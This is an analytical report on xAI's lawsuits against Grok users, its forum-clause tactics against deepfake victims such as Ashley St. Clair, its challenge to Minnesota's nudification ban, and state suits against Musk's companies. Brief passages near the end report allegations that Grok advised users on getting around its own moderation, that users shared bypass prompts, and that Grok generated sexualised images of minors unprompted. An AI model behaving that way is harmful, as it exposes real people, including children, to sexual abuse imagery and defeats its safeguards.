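Harwood and Bloodworth are the only people xAI is known to have sued over images they allegedly made with Grok. The company has also used its terms of service against people who complained about Grok. In January 2026 it sued a woman over where she had filed her lawsuit about deepfakes of her, and it has tried to move other victims' cases to Texas. xAI also cited its suit against a user when it challenged a Minnesota law against AI tools that undress people.

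### Two suits and 52,222 suspended accounts

The press had reported no third user suit by early December 2026, but two is a minimum because news coverage is a poor way to count lawsuits. A Reuters story of 2 October, carried by MPR News as *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), mentions that xAI has begun suing "users", but links only to the July report on Harwood. Harrison Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026), published in late November, mentions only one July suit against one user. If a technology site can leave out Bloodworth four months after xAI sued him, reporters could also have missed a third defendant, since a contract claim against a private person doesn't stand out among the hundreds of thousands of civil cases that federal courts receive each year.

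There is weak evidence that the number of suits against users stayed low. X's long reply to the November suits by Virginia and Oregon called for people who misuse Grok to be prosecuted. In the passages Harrison Dupré quotes, the company doesn't mention suing anyone itself, although a growing list of such suits would have helped its case.

xAI said it had suspended 52,222 accounts, so its two suits amount to about one for every 26,000 suspensions. This ratio is rough because one person can hold several accounts and the number of suspensions has presumably grown since July.

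Police had arrested both men before xAI sued them, so their names were already public. To sue an anonymous user, a company often must first sue a "John Doe" and then demand records from internet providers. That takes time and money, and the user may turn out to have no lawyer or assets.

For nearly everybody else, enforcement has meant losing an account and perhaps being reported to NCMEC. Harrison Dupré writes that, according to NCMEC, xAI's reports almost always lack key information, which makes more than 90% of them useless.

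### Was Harwood the first user xAI sued?

Stanciuc wrote that the Harwood suit is "understood to be" the first case by an AI company against a user over its own system's output. Tech Brew said it was "likely" the first time an AI lab had sued a user over how he used its product, and Brittain more carefully called it one of the first. Nothing in the later coverage contradicts these descriptions, but they are narrow. xAI had already sued Ashley St. Clair six months earlier for breaking its terms of service.

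St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, filed her own case against xAI in New York on 15 January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports her allegation that Grok altered real photographs of her, some from her childhood, to show her naked or in other sexual contexts. She said she had asked publicly and privately for the images to be removed, and that xAI had failed to take them down.

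xAI moved her case from a state court to a federal one. It also opened a case against her in Texas. News reports called this a countersuit, but a counterclaim normally belongs to the case it answers, and xAI started a separate one. Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* lists it as a contract dispute with its own number, before Judge Reed O'Connor.

xAI wants money from her for suing in New York and not in Texas, and argues that she accepted its terms by using Grok. Her answer is still that her case concerns other people's use of Grok and not her own. She called xAI's suit "really just ridiculous" in her interview with Fortune, and in April she asked Judge O'Connor to dismiss it, calling it "jurisdictional bullying", Law360 reports.

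Her argument has to overcome the clause's broad wording. According to ConductAtlas' *Exclusive Jurisdiction In Texas Federal And State Courts*, a record kept by a service that tracks online terms, xAI's clause covers all disputes related to the terms or the service. A judge could decide that a picture generated by Grok is related to the service no matter who typed the request. Oddly, that reading would require St. Clair to sue in Texas because she had also used Grok, while someone who had never used it could sue over an identical picture wherever the law allows.

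The New York court has mostly sided with xAI on where the case should be heard. Mealey's reports that the judge asked in January why the case shouldn't go to Texas, later ordered the move, and refused to delay it while St. Clair sought a writ of mandamus. Appeals courts rarely grant this writ, which corrects a lower court in the middle of a case. By December, the press had reported no decision on her petition and none from Judge O'Connor on whether to dismiss xAI's suit.

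If St. Clair's case ends up in Texas, xAI's suit against her will be mainly about money. When someone sues in the wrong court, the other side's main loss is usually the cost of dealing with the case there. xAI hasn't publicly itemised its claim, but it may well amount to asking her to pay part of its legal bill, as it is asking Harwood to do under a different promise in its terms.

xAI accuses Harwood of making sexual images of other people, but it is suing St. Clair for going to court, and nobody accuses her of making such images. The Harwood suit might discourage people from misusing Grok, while the St. Clair suit is more likely to discourage other complainants, who now know that they could end up owing the company money. xAI has a stronger legal position against St. Clair than against Harwood, because American courts regularly enforce clauses about where to sue, but none is known to have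 made a consumer pay a platform's defence costs.

### Why Wichita Falls?

Clauses naming the courts where disputes must be heard are common. ConductAtlas counts such clauses on 272 of the 352 platforms it follows. xAI's clause names the federal court for the Northern District of Texas and the state courts of Wichita and Tarrant counties.

The choice of court is more unusual. X has directed users' lawsuits to the same federal district since November 2024, although its headquarters in Bastrop are in the Western District. Eric Goldman told KQED that companies usually choose courts near their own facilities, and he called X's choice "a form of judge shopping". X did not answer the station's questions about it. Fortune noted that Republican presidents appointed 10 of the Northern District's 11 active judges. The district also assigns cases according to the division in which they are filed, while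 most federal courts assign them at random.

The clause obliges xAI to sue users in the Northern District, which has seven divisions. xAI sued both Harwood and St. Clair in the Wichita Falls division, where Judge O'Connor has for years handled nearly all the civil cases. A plaintiff who picks a division with few judges has a good idea of who will hear the case. Neither defendant has an obvious connection with Wichita Falls, which is well over 1,000 kilometres from Harwood's home state.

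O'Connor has presided over other lawsuits involving X. KQED reports that his financial disclosure for 2023 listed Tesla stock, though he may have sold it since. According to Fortune, he has sometimes refused to step aside, but he stepped aside at least once after his holdings drew scrutiny. Tesla is not a party to either of xAI's cases.

None of this shows how he would rule on the demand for defence costs, where he has to apply the Texas Supreme Court's decisions on indemnities.

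### The attempt to move the San José lawsuit

xAI has also used a Texas clause defensively, in the proposed class action that began in California in January 2026. By the summer four people were suing under pseudonyms before Judge P. Casey Pitts in San José. xAI asked him to pause the case and to move it to the Northern District of Texas.

Under *Atlantic Marine v. U.S. District Court* (2013), a federal judge should almost always send a case to the court named in a valid forum clause. The plaintiffs therefore had to argue that they had never agreed to one.

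xAI relies on the "Got it" clicks of the three who have X accounts. Their lawyers reply that X changed the terms again while the lawsuit was running. One plaintiff opened his account in March 2009, when X's terms didn't yet say that users would be bound by later versions, according to KQED. The fourth is not alleged to use X at all, so it is hard to see how X's contract could bind that person.

xAI could point out that three judges in the same California district had already enforced X's clause. At least one such transfer is weak support, though. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp., et al* (2026), the judge followed an earlier decision and sent the case to Texas after the plaintiff had failed to oppose the move.

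In September, a judge refused to pause a California deepfake class action or move it to Texas. This was almost certainly Judge Pitts, because xAI had asked him to do both. The news coverage does not give his reasons, so it is unclear whether he rejected the contract itself or refused on other grounds.

In *Skaggs v. X.AI*, a proposed class action about privacy in the same courthouse, Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused on 13 August to move the case to Texas, PPC Land reports. She found that neither Grok's sign-up page nor its chat screen had given the plaintiff conspicuous enough notice of the terms, so he had not formed a contract with xAI by creating an account and typing questions into Grok.

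| Case | Whose terms xAI or X relied on | Decision on moving to Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Trupia | X's | Moved, without opposition |
| St. Clair | xAI's user terms | New York judge ordered the move |
| Skaggs | xAI's, for Grok | Refused: no contract |
| San José deepfake suit | X's | Refused |

*Skaggs* could matter a lot to the user suits, because the indemnity is part of the same terms as the forum clause. If someone who signs up for Grok in the ordinary way has not agreed to the terms, he hasn't promised to pay xAI's lawyers either. But Judge O'Connor doesn't have to follow a California judge's ruling, and Harwood may have seen a different sign-up page. Harwood would also have to raise the point, and a defendant who doesn't answer the complaint gives up his best chance to show the judge how the page looked.

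### The dispute over the plaintiffs' names

xAI also tried to make the San José plaintiffs use their real names. Law360's *DOE v. X.AI Corp. et al* dates a report of this request to 18 May. xAI argued that the plaintiffs had not shown that they needed pseudonyms to protect their privacy. It later asked the court to overturn an order that had allowed them.

American courts normally expect plaintiffs to sue under their own names, and a defendant can fairly complain that anonymous accusers damage its reputation without risking their own. California's federal courts weigh these concerns against the harm a plaintiff fears and whether the fear is reasonable. On 30 July the judge found the plaintiffs' fears of harm and retaliation reasonable and let them keep their pseudonyms, according to *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (Kim, 2026).

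xAI seems to have known who at least three of the plaintiffs were, since it told the court how often each had clicked "Got it". Publishing their names would mainly have informed everybody else. For a person suing over sexual images, that could mean strangers searching for the pictures. It could therefore have led some plaintiffs to drop out, whatever xAI's purpose was.

### The challenge to Minnesota's law

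On 27 July, less than two weeks after suing Harwood, xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, over the state's new ban on "nudification", which the legislature had passed by 197 votes to 1. The law forbids website operators and software developers to let users alter or generate an image of an identifiable person to show an intimate body part that the original photograph did not show. It applies only if the result is realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to the individual pictured.

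Most deepfake laws punish the people who make the images, according to the Associated Press report *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI 'nudification' tech* (Levy and Ortutay, 2026). Minnesota's law instead makes the tool's supplier responsible. xAI would face the law's penalties even if a user had broken the company's rules, so winning a suit against that user would not be a defence.

xAI doesn't dispute that the state may act against the distribution of fake nudes of people who did not consent. It says the law also covers pictures whose subject agreed to them or even made them, and that the definition of an intimate part takes in areas people routinely show in public. Texas has a narrower law, which Levy and Ortutay also describe. There, the owner of a site or app is liable if it knew the person hadn't consented or failed to take the image down promptly after a complaint.

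xAI had cited its suit against a user as proof of its efforts. Minnesota's lawyers argued that remedies after the event do not reach everyone. In their brief, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office cited testimony that more than half of victims don't know who made the images of them. One witness told legislators that a trusted friend had made sexual images of her and more than 80 other women. A suit against such a man would come after he had harmed all of them.

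The state also argued that any free-speech rights at stake belong to Grok's users, not to xAI. Courts sometimes let a business assert its customers' rights, as booksellers have done, but xAI would then be defending users' freedom in Minnesota while suing two of them elsewhere. It can reconcile the two by saying that it is protecting lawful pictures and suing over unlawful ones. If xAI instead claimed Grok's pictures as its own speech, it would have more trouble calling Grok a neutral tool in the Harwood case.

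On 18 August the US Justice Department filed a statement in the case, arguing that Minnesota's law goes further than federal restrictions and warning that a patchwork of state rules could hold back the AI industry. Headlines such as Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026) described this as support, but Gizmodo noted that the department did not explicitly ask the judge to suspend the law. Three days later, Mealey's reported in *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI's Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (2026) that the state had asked the court to dismiss xAI's case.

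xAI lost three times before Judge Donovan Frank. On 31 July he refused to stop the law from taking effect the next day, as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced in *Judge denies X.AI's attempt to stop Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). On 4 September he refused to suspend it during the case, partly because of xAI's delay in suing. On that point the state had given him a telling comparison. Three groups of opponents had challenged another Minnesota law, on prediction markets, by early June, although the governor had signed it only on 26 May. A few days after his September ruling the judge also refused to suspend the nudification ban during xAI's appeal, according to Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*.

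The federal appeals court in St. Louis then put the law on hold on 2 October while the appeal continues. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Judges in that circuit are supposed to suspend a state statute only if the challenger is likely to win, so the order is encouraging for xAI. It is not an endorsement of the user suits, because the court may have acted purely on free-speech grounds. MPR News reported that xAI had also told the court it has "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people.

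### How much of this was one plan?

xAI has itself drawn two of the connections between these cases. In the Harwood complaint it linked the user to lawsuits by his alleged victims, by asking him to pay for its defence. In the Minnesota complaint it used a user suit as evidence of responsible conduct. The second link was probably a small part of a 38-page document, since Levy and Ortutay list account suspensions and reports of suspected CSAM among xAI's enforcement measures but don't mention lawsuits against users.

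In the published accounts, xAI does not connect its suit against St. Clair or its opposition to pseudonyms with the suits against the two men. The idea of a wider strategy comes from commentators, including Harrison Dupré, who described the companies as taking pains to put the blame on users.

The dates also make it less likely that the strategy was a single plan drawn up in response to the Grok scandal. X adopted its clause steering cases to Texas more than a year before the scandal, and one of Musk's companies was already challenging a Minnesota law on election deepfakes in 2025. xAI began asking users to pay for its defence against the people in the pictures only in July 2026.

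## How was the strategy received?

Most of the published reaction to xAI's suits against users was hostile. Critics agreed that people who make sexual images of children should be held responsible, but they objected to a company suing customers over images its own product had generated. One official request was in xAI's favour. In January 2026, more than thirty attorneys general had asked the company what it intended to do about such users, though three of their states later sued xAI itself.

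### The case for suing users

On 3 January Musk posted that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot* recounts the reasoning he gave on 14 January. He argued that Grok refuses illegal requests and acts only on what a user asks for, and that if "adversarial hacking" of a prompt leads to something unexpected, the company fixes the bug immediately.

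The first post appeared before much of the misuse xAI alleges, so both accused men could have seen it in time. Harwood's alleged misuse continued for 46 days after the post, and the AI Incident Database dates Bloodworth's to 22 April. But the post contained no threat like the July demand. Users who upload CSAM to X can expect to lose their accounts, be reported to NCMEC and be prosecuted, but not to pay X's legal costs. Mike Masnick wrote in Techdirt that he couldn't recall a platform suing one of its own users for using its tools.

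In the Harwood complaint, xAI promises to seek "civil accountability against bad actors who abuse its tool to harm others", in addition to account bans and reports to NCMEC.

The attorneys general had already asked xAI to take action against users who made such images. The Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI* lists this among four things they wanted xAI to explain, along with how it would stop Grok from producing the images, remove existing ones, and let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their content. The U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *Attorney General Gordon C. Rhea Demands Action from xAI* lists Oregon, Virginia and New Mexico among the signatories, so those states can hardly object to xAI taking action against users. But a suit against a user meets only one of the four demands and does not limit what Grok can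 produce.

Masnick accepts part of xAI's argument too. He has long held that users, not platforms, should be liable for what they do online, and he wrote that Harwood had done something "genuinely monstrous" if the allegations hold up. The A.V. Club, citing Ars Technica, reports that xAI assisted in Harwood's arrest.

No child-safety group seems to have publicly welcomed the suits. Tech Brew's report was one of the less hostile in July. It called the Harwood suit one way for xAI to show it was doing something about the images, and said a win could set a precedent that users are responsible for how they use an AI system's built-in features.

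### What the critics objected to

Several critics brought up Musk's own behaviour. Masnick recalls that after someone asked Grok to put a bikini on a well-known picture of Ben Affleck smoking, Musk asked for a version with his own head and replied "perfect". According to Deepfake Watch, he also reposted a bikini edit of Bill Gates. Masnick objects that the joke advertised that Grok would undress almost anyone in public. The published accounts contain no reply from xAI on this point. Nobody suggests that Musk asked for illegal images, and a joke picture of oneself harms nobody else. Musk's behaviour bears more on what xAI should have foreseen than on whether Harwood broke the rules.

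The A.V. Club accused Musk of declining to update Grok's safeguards while keeping "spicy mode" behind a paywall. The first accusation is too strong, because xAI did add restrictions in January, although Reuters could still get sexualised images out of Grok in February. xAI replies that Grok repeatedly refused Harwood's requests and he kept trying. Deepfake Watch wrote that Musk had promised to fix bugs immediately, but six months later "the patch to this bug turns out to be a lawsuit against the customer". That is a little unfair, since a company can improve its filters and sue people at the same time, though only the filters protect the next person whose photograph somebody uploads.

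Better filters at one company would not end the problem either. Deepfake Watch describes a three-month investigation by the journalist Adrija Bose and the civic-tech group Tattle into the trade in "nudify" tools. They traced a supply chain of freely downloadable models, European servers and local payment agents. Copies replace whatever is taken down. People can turn to these tools if Grok refuses their requests or if they fear being sued by xAI.

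Deepfake Watch also argues that xAI is trying to escape a trend in American courts, which have begun to hold technology companies responsible for how they design their products. In its most relevant example, a Delaware court decided that Meta's liability over child safety resulted from the company's own deliberate design choices, and so allowed Meta's insurers to refuse to pay. xAI wants its users to pay similar costs. It responds to the argument about design by claiming that Grok is a neutral tool.

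Deepfake Watch also found the timing of the Harwood suit suspicious. It dates the Wyoming woman's allegations in the California class action to 7 July, a week before xAI sued, while other coverage dates them to 14 July, the day of the suit. Even the earlier date would be weak evidence of a motive, because police had arrested Harwood in February and xAI could have been preparing its complaint for months.

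xAI's enforcement figures did not persuade Deepfake Watch, which set them beside the Wyoming plaintiff's claim that the company's single report about her had only the original, innocent photograph attached. xAI can point to the arrests, and a company can send many useful reports and still fail badly in one case.

Deepfake Watch thought Harwood made an ideal test case because nobody could sympathize with him, and it worried that attention to users would distract people from Grok itself. That worry looks misplaced so far, given what the states did in November.

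### Lawyers' reactions

Politico described the strategy as unusual and aggressive. In January Carrie Goldberg, who represents one victim, Ashley St. Clair, had similarly called xAI's countersuit against her client highly unusual, UNB reported. That dispute was about where St. Clair could sue, not about defence costs.

Other victims' lawyers, including the Potts firm in Arkansas, have mostly discussed xAI's own conduct. Lieff Cabraser's *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis* (2026) describes the firm's class action as a case about a company that knowingly designed, marketed and profited from an image generator.

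David Himelfarb, a Toronto lawyer, said that technology companies had successfully argued in the past that they only hosted their users' content. "That defense is falling apart," he told Law.com, in remarks that the ABA Journal repeated. His remarks may help explain why xAI wanted another defense, but he made them before xAI had sued any user over images, so he was not assessing the July strategy.

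Independent legal scholars have published little about the demand for defence costs. In his interview with KQED, Eric Goldman criticised a different clause, which sends X's users to Texas courts. Masnick, a technology commentator and not a lawyer, gave the indemnity clause one of the closest readings in the press.

### July and August compared

The Harwood suit attracted far more argument than the August report. At least a dozen outlets covered it in July, including Reuters, CNN, the Guardian, Engadget and Geo News in Pakistan. The suit was new, reporters could quote the complaint, and the company that filed it was itself a defendant, a contrast that Futurism, Techdirt and The A.V. Club all used in their headlines. Stanciuc treated the suit more soberly, as a test of who is responsible for what Grok makes.

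Politico's August report spread quickly to Greece and Russia, but most retellings repeated the facts without debating them. Counting articles is a crude measure, since one CNN story may have had more readers than all the Greek and Russian ones combined.

By late November the suits were getting little press coverage. Reuters mentioned them in one sentence at the end of its story on Virginia and Oregon. The Associated Press and The Record covered the same news without mentioning them.

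### Would a civil bill deter anybody?

The suits could not have stopped the two men xAI chose to sue, because police had already arrested them. A court order could still keep them off Grok later, and the publicity might discourage other people.

Harwood faces eight felony counts, each of which carries up to ten years in prison under South Carolina law. A person willing to risk that is unlikely to be deterred by xAI's legal bill, especially one that a court may refuse to enforce and that he probably couldn't pay. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in his research review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the likelihood of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. The user suits add little to the likelihood of being caught, because xAI has sued only two people and had already counted at least 244 arrests by mid-July.

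The threat of a lawsuit might work better on people who don't think of themselves as criminals. A man who uses Grok to undress a colleague in a photo may not expect the police to take an interest, and he may have a salary and savings to lose. xAI's terms forbid this even if his state's criminal law doesn't. But xAI is not known to have sued anyone over images of adults alone, and the people it has sued are the kind of offender that civil suits are least likely to deter.

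There is no published evidence that anybody changed their behaviour. A fair test would compare how often people tried to make illegal images, per million requests, before and after mid-July. xAI could probably run this test from its own logs, but the totals in the Harwood complaint cover only the period before the suit.

Musk's January warning is a rough earlier test of the strategy. Six days after he posted it, xAI restricted image editing to paying users, which suggests that the warning wasn't enough. Harwood and Bloodworth allegedly kept making images long after it. But these two cases can't show how well the warning worked, because xAI would never have noticed anyone who heeded it.

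Childlight, a British research institute, counted about 4,700 reports of AI-made child abuse material in 2023 and more than 400,000 in 2025, according to Life.ru's *Маска потащили в суд из-за непристойных дипфейков, созданных чат-ботом Grok* (2026). This growth makes it harder to tell whether lawsuits deter people, because reports could keep rising even if some were put off.

### Virginia and Oregon sue the company

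On 23 November Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue over Grok's images, according to *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Claims Journal. The story doesn't connect the states' decision to sue with xAI's suits against users. Several attorneys general had already been investigating Grok, and Virginia had warned the companies in October that it might take legal action, as Free Press Journal's *Virginia & Oregon Sue Elon Musk's Companies* (2026) reports. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, told Reuters that the states had stepped in because the federal government had not.

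The two states coordinated their cases. Besides the claim that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safety, Oregon accuses them of hiding known risks and of "unconscionable" practices (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, Newsweek).

Virginia emphasizes motive, alleging that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards to push a lagging product to tens of millions of new users. The state quotes the standing instructions xAI published for Grok, under which words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean a minor. "Weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature," Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones wrote in the complaint (quoted in Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, Associated Press). His Oregon counterpart, Dan Rayfield, used nearly the same words in his office's announcement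 (Duncan, 2026, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones*). The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) also reports Virginia's claim that Musk himself led the decision to build a strategy on sexual content.

Virginia also says X misled people in January about its fixes. Users could still make the images in Grok's separate app and on its website. Users also openly shared prompts that got around the remaining limits, and the companies allegedly did not act on them promptly. The state argues that restricting the feature to subscribers simply made the abuse profitable.

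The Record reports that almost 30% of the images CCDH found of children were still on X at least a week after someone flagged them. If the percentage refers to the 101 such images in CCDH's sample, that is about 30 images.

Investigators from Jones's office in Virginia reported that Grok's own responses included advice on how to get around its moderation, which contradicts xAI's portrayal of its users. If so, getting past the safeguards may have taken much less cunning than xAI attributes to Harwood. However, the finding comes from the state's own tests, not from Harwood's accounts.

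Both states want SpaceX to reimburse their legal costs. This is a far more conventional request than xAI's, because each state is asking only for the costs of its own case.

### The company's answer in November

xAI, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, responded the same day in a statement that it posted on X and emailed to Newsweek. Sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent", it said, whether real or AI-generated. It blamed the users, saying that those who had tried to make such material with Grok Imagine had knowingly broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The company said it had acted promptly to tighten its protections earlier in the year and kept adjusting them "as these abusers change tactics". On that description, some offenders had responded to enforcement by adapting and not by stopping.

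In the passage that Rankin quotes, the company also promised to continue working with the authorities "via all available means to pursue these bad actors". The measures it named were action against accounts and reports to the police. That wording could include more suits like Harwood's, but the promise is about helping the authorities, and the company announced no new suits.

Reuters noted that the post did not directly address the states' lawsuits. It does not specifically answer the charge that the company removed safeguards to attract users. It says that the protections "are designed to refuse" requests for explicit images of minors or real people, which describes an intention rather than a result. The post is also a new public assurance about Grok's safety, and the states are suing partly because they say earlier assurances were false. Harrison Dupré wrote that for the people in the images,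 the company's claims were "too little, too late".

### New Mexico

New Mexico followed on 1 December, suing Musk personally as well as his companies (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). The state says Grok generated dozens of sexualised images of New Mexican adults and children without their knowledge or consent. The Express Tribune's *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026) is about the same case, but its headline mistakenly gives the plaintiff as Mexico.

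The state's most damaging allegation, as reported in Faisal's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (2026), is that staff, testers and users repeatedly told xAI and Musk that Grok tended to generate such images, sometimes without being asked, and that managers dismissed the warnings. If Grok did this without being asked, Musk was wrong to say in January that it acts only on users' requests, and there would be no user to sue for the result. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) notes that the state's announcement doesn't say when the warnings came. Warnings from before the editing feature launched would be much worse for xAI than warnings from January, when complaints were already widespread.

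New Mexico also accuses xAI of training Grok on photographs posted on X "without notice or consent". The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said that technology companies cannot release a product that foreseeably harms families and then "claim they have no responsibility". He rejects the reasoning behind the suits against Harwood and Bloodworth, although he doesn't mention those suits in the published part of his statement.

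| | Virginia | Oregon | New Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of suit | 23 November 2026 | 23 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
| Court | State court in Richmond | Multnomah County Circuit Court | First Judicial District Court, Santa Fe |
| Defendants | Musk's companies | Musk's companies | Musk and his companies |
| Law | Consumer Protection Act | Unlawful Trade Practices Act | Unfair Practices Act |
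| Penalty per wilful violation | $2,500 | Up to $25,000 | $5,000 |

None of the states has yet proved its allegations. The total penalties would depend on how the courts count violations. If New Mexico could count only images of its own residents, fifty images would bring a penalty of $250,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. The penalty would be far larger if the state could count every misleading statement to every user there. All three states also want the defendants to give up their profits from the alleged violations.
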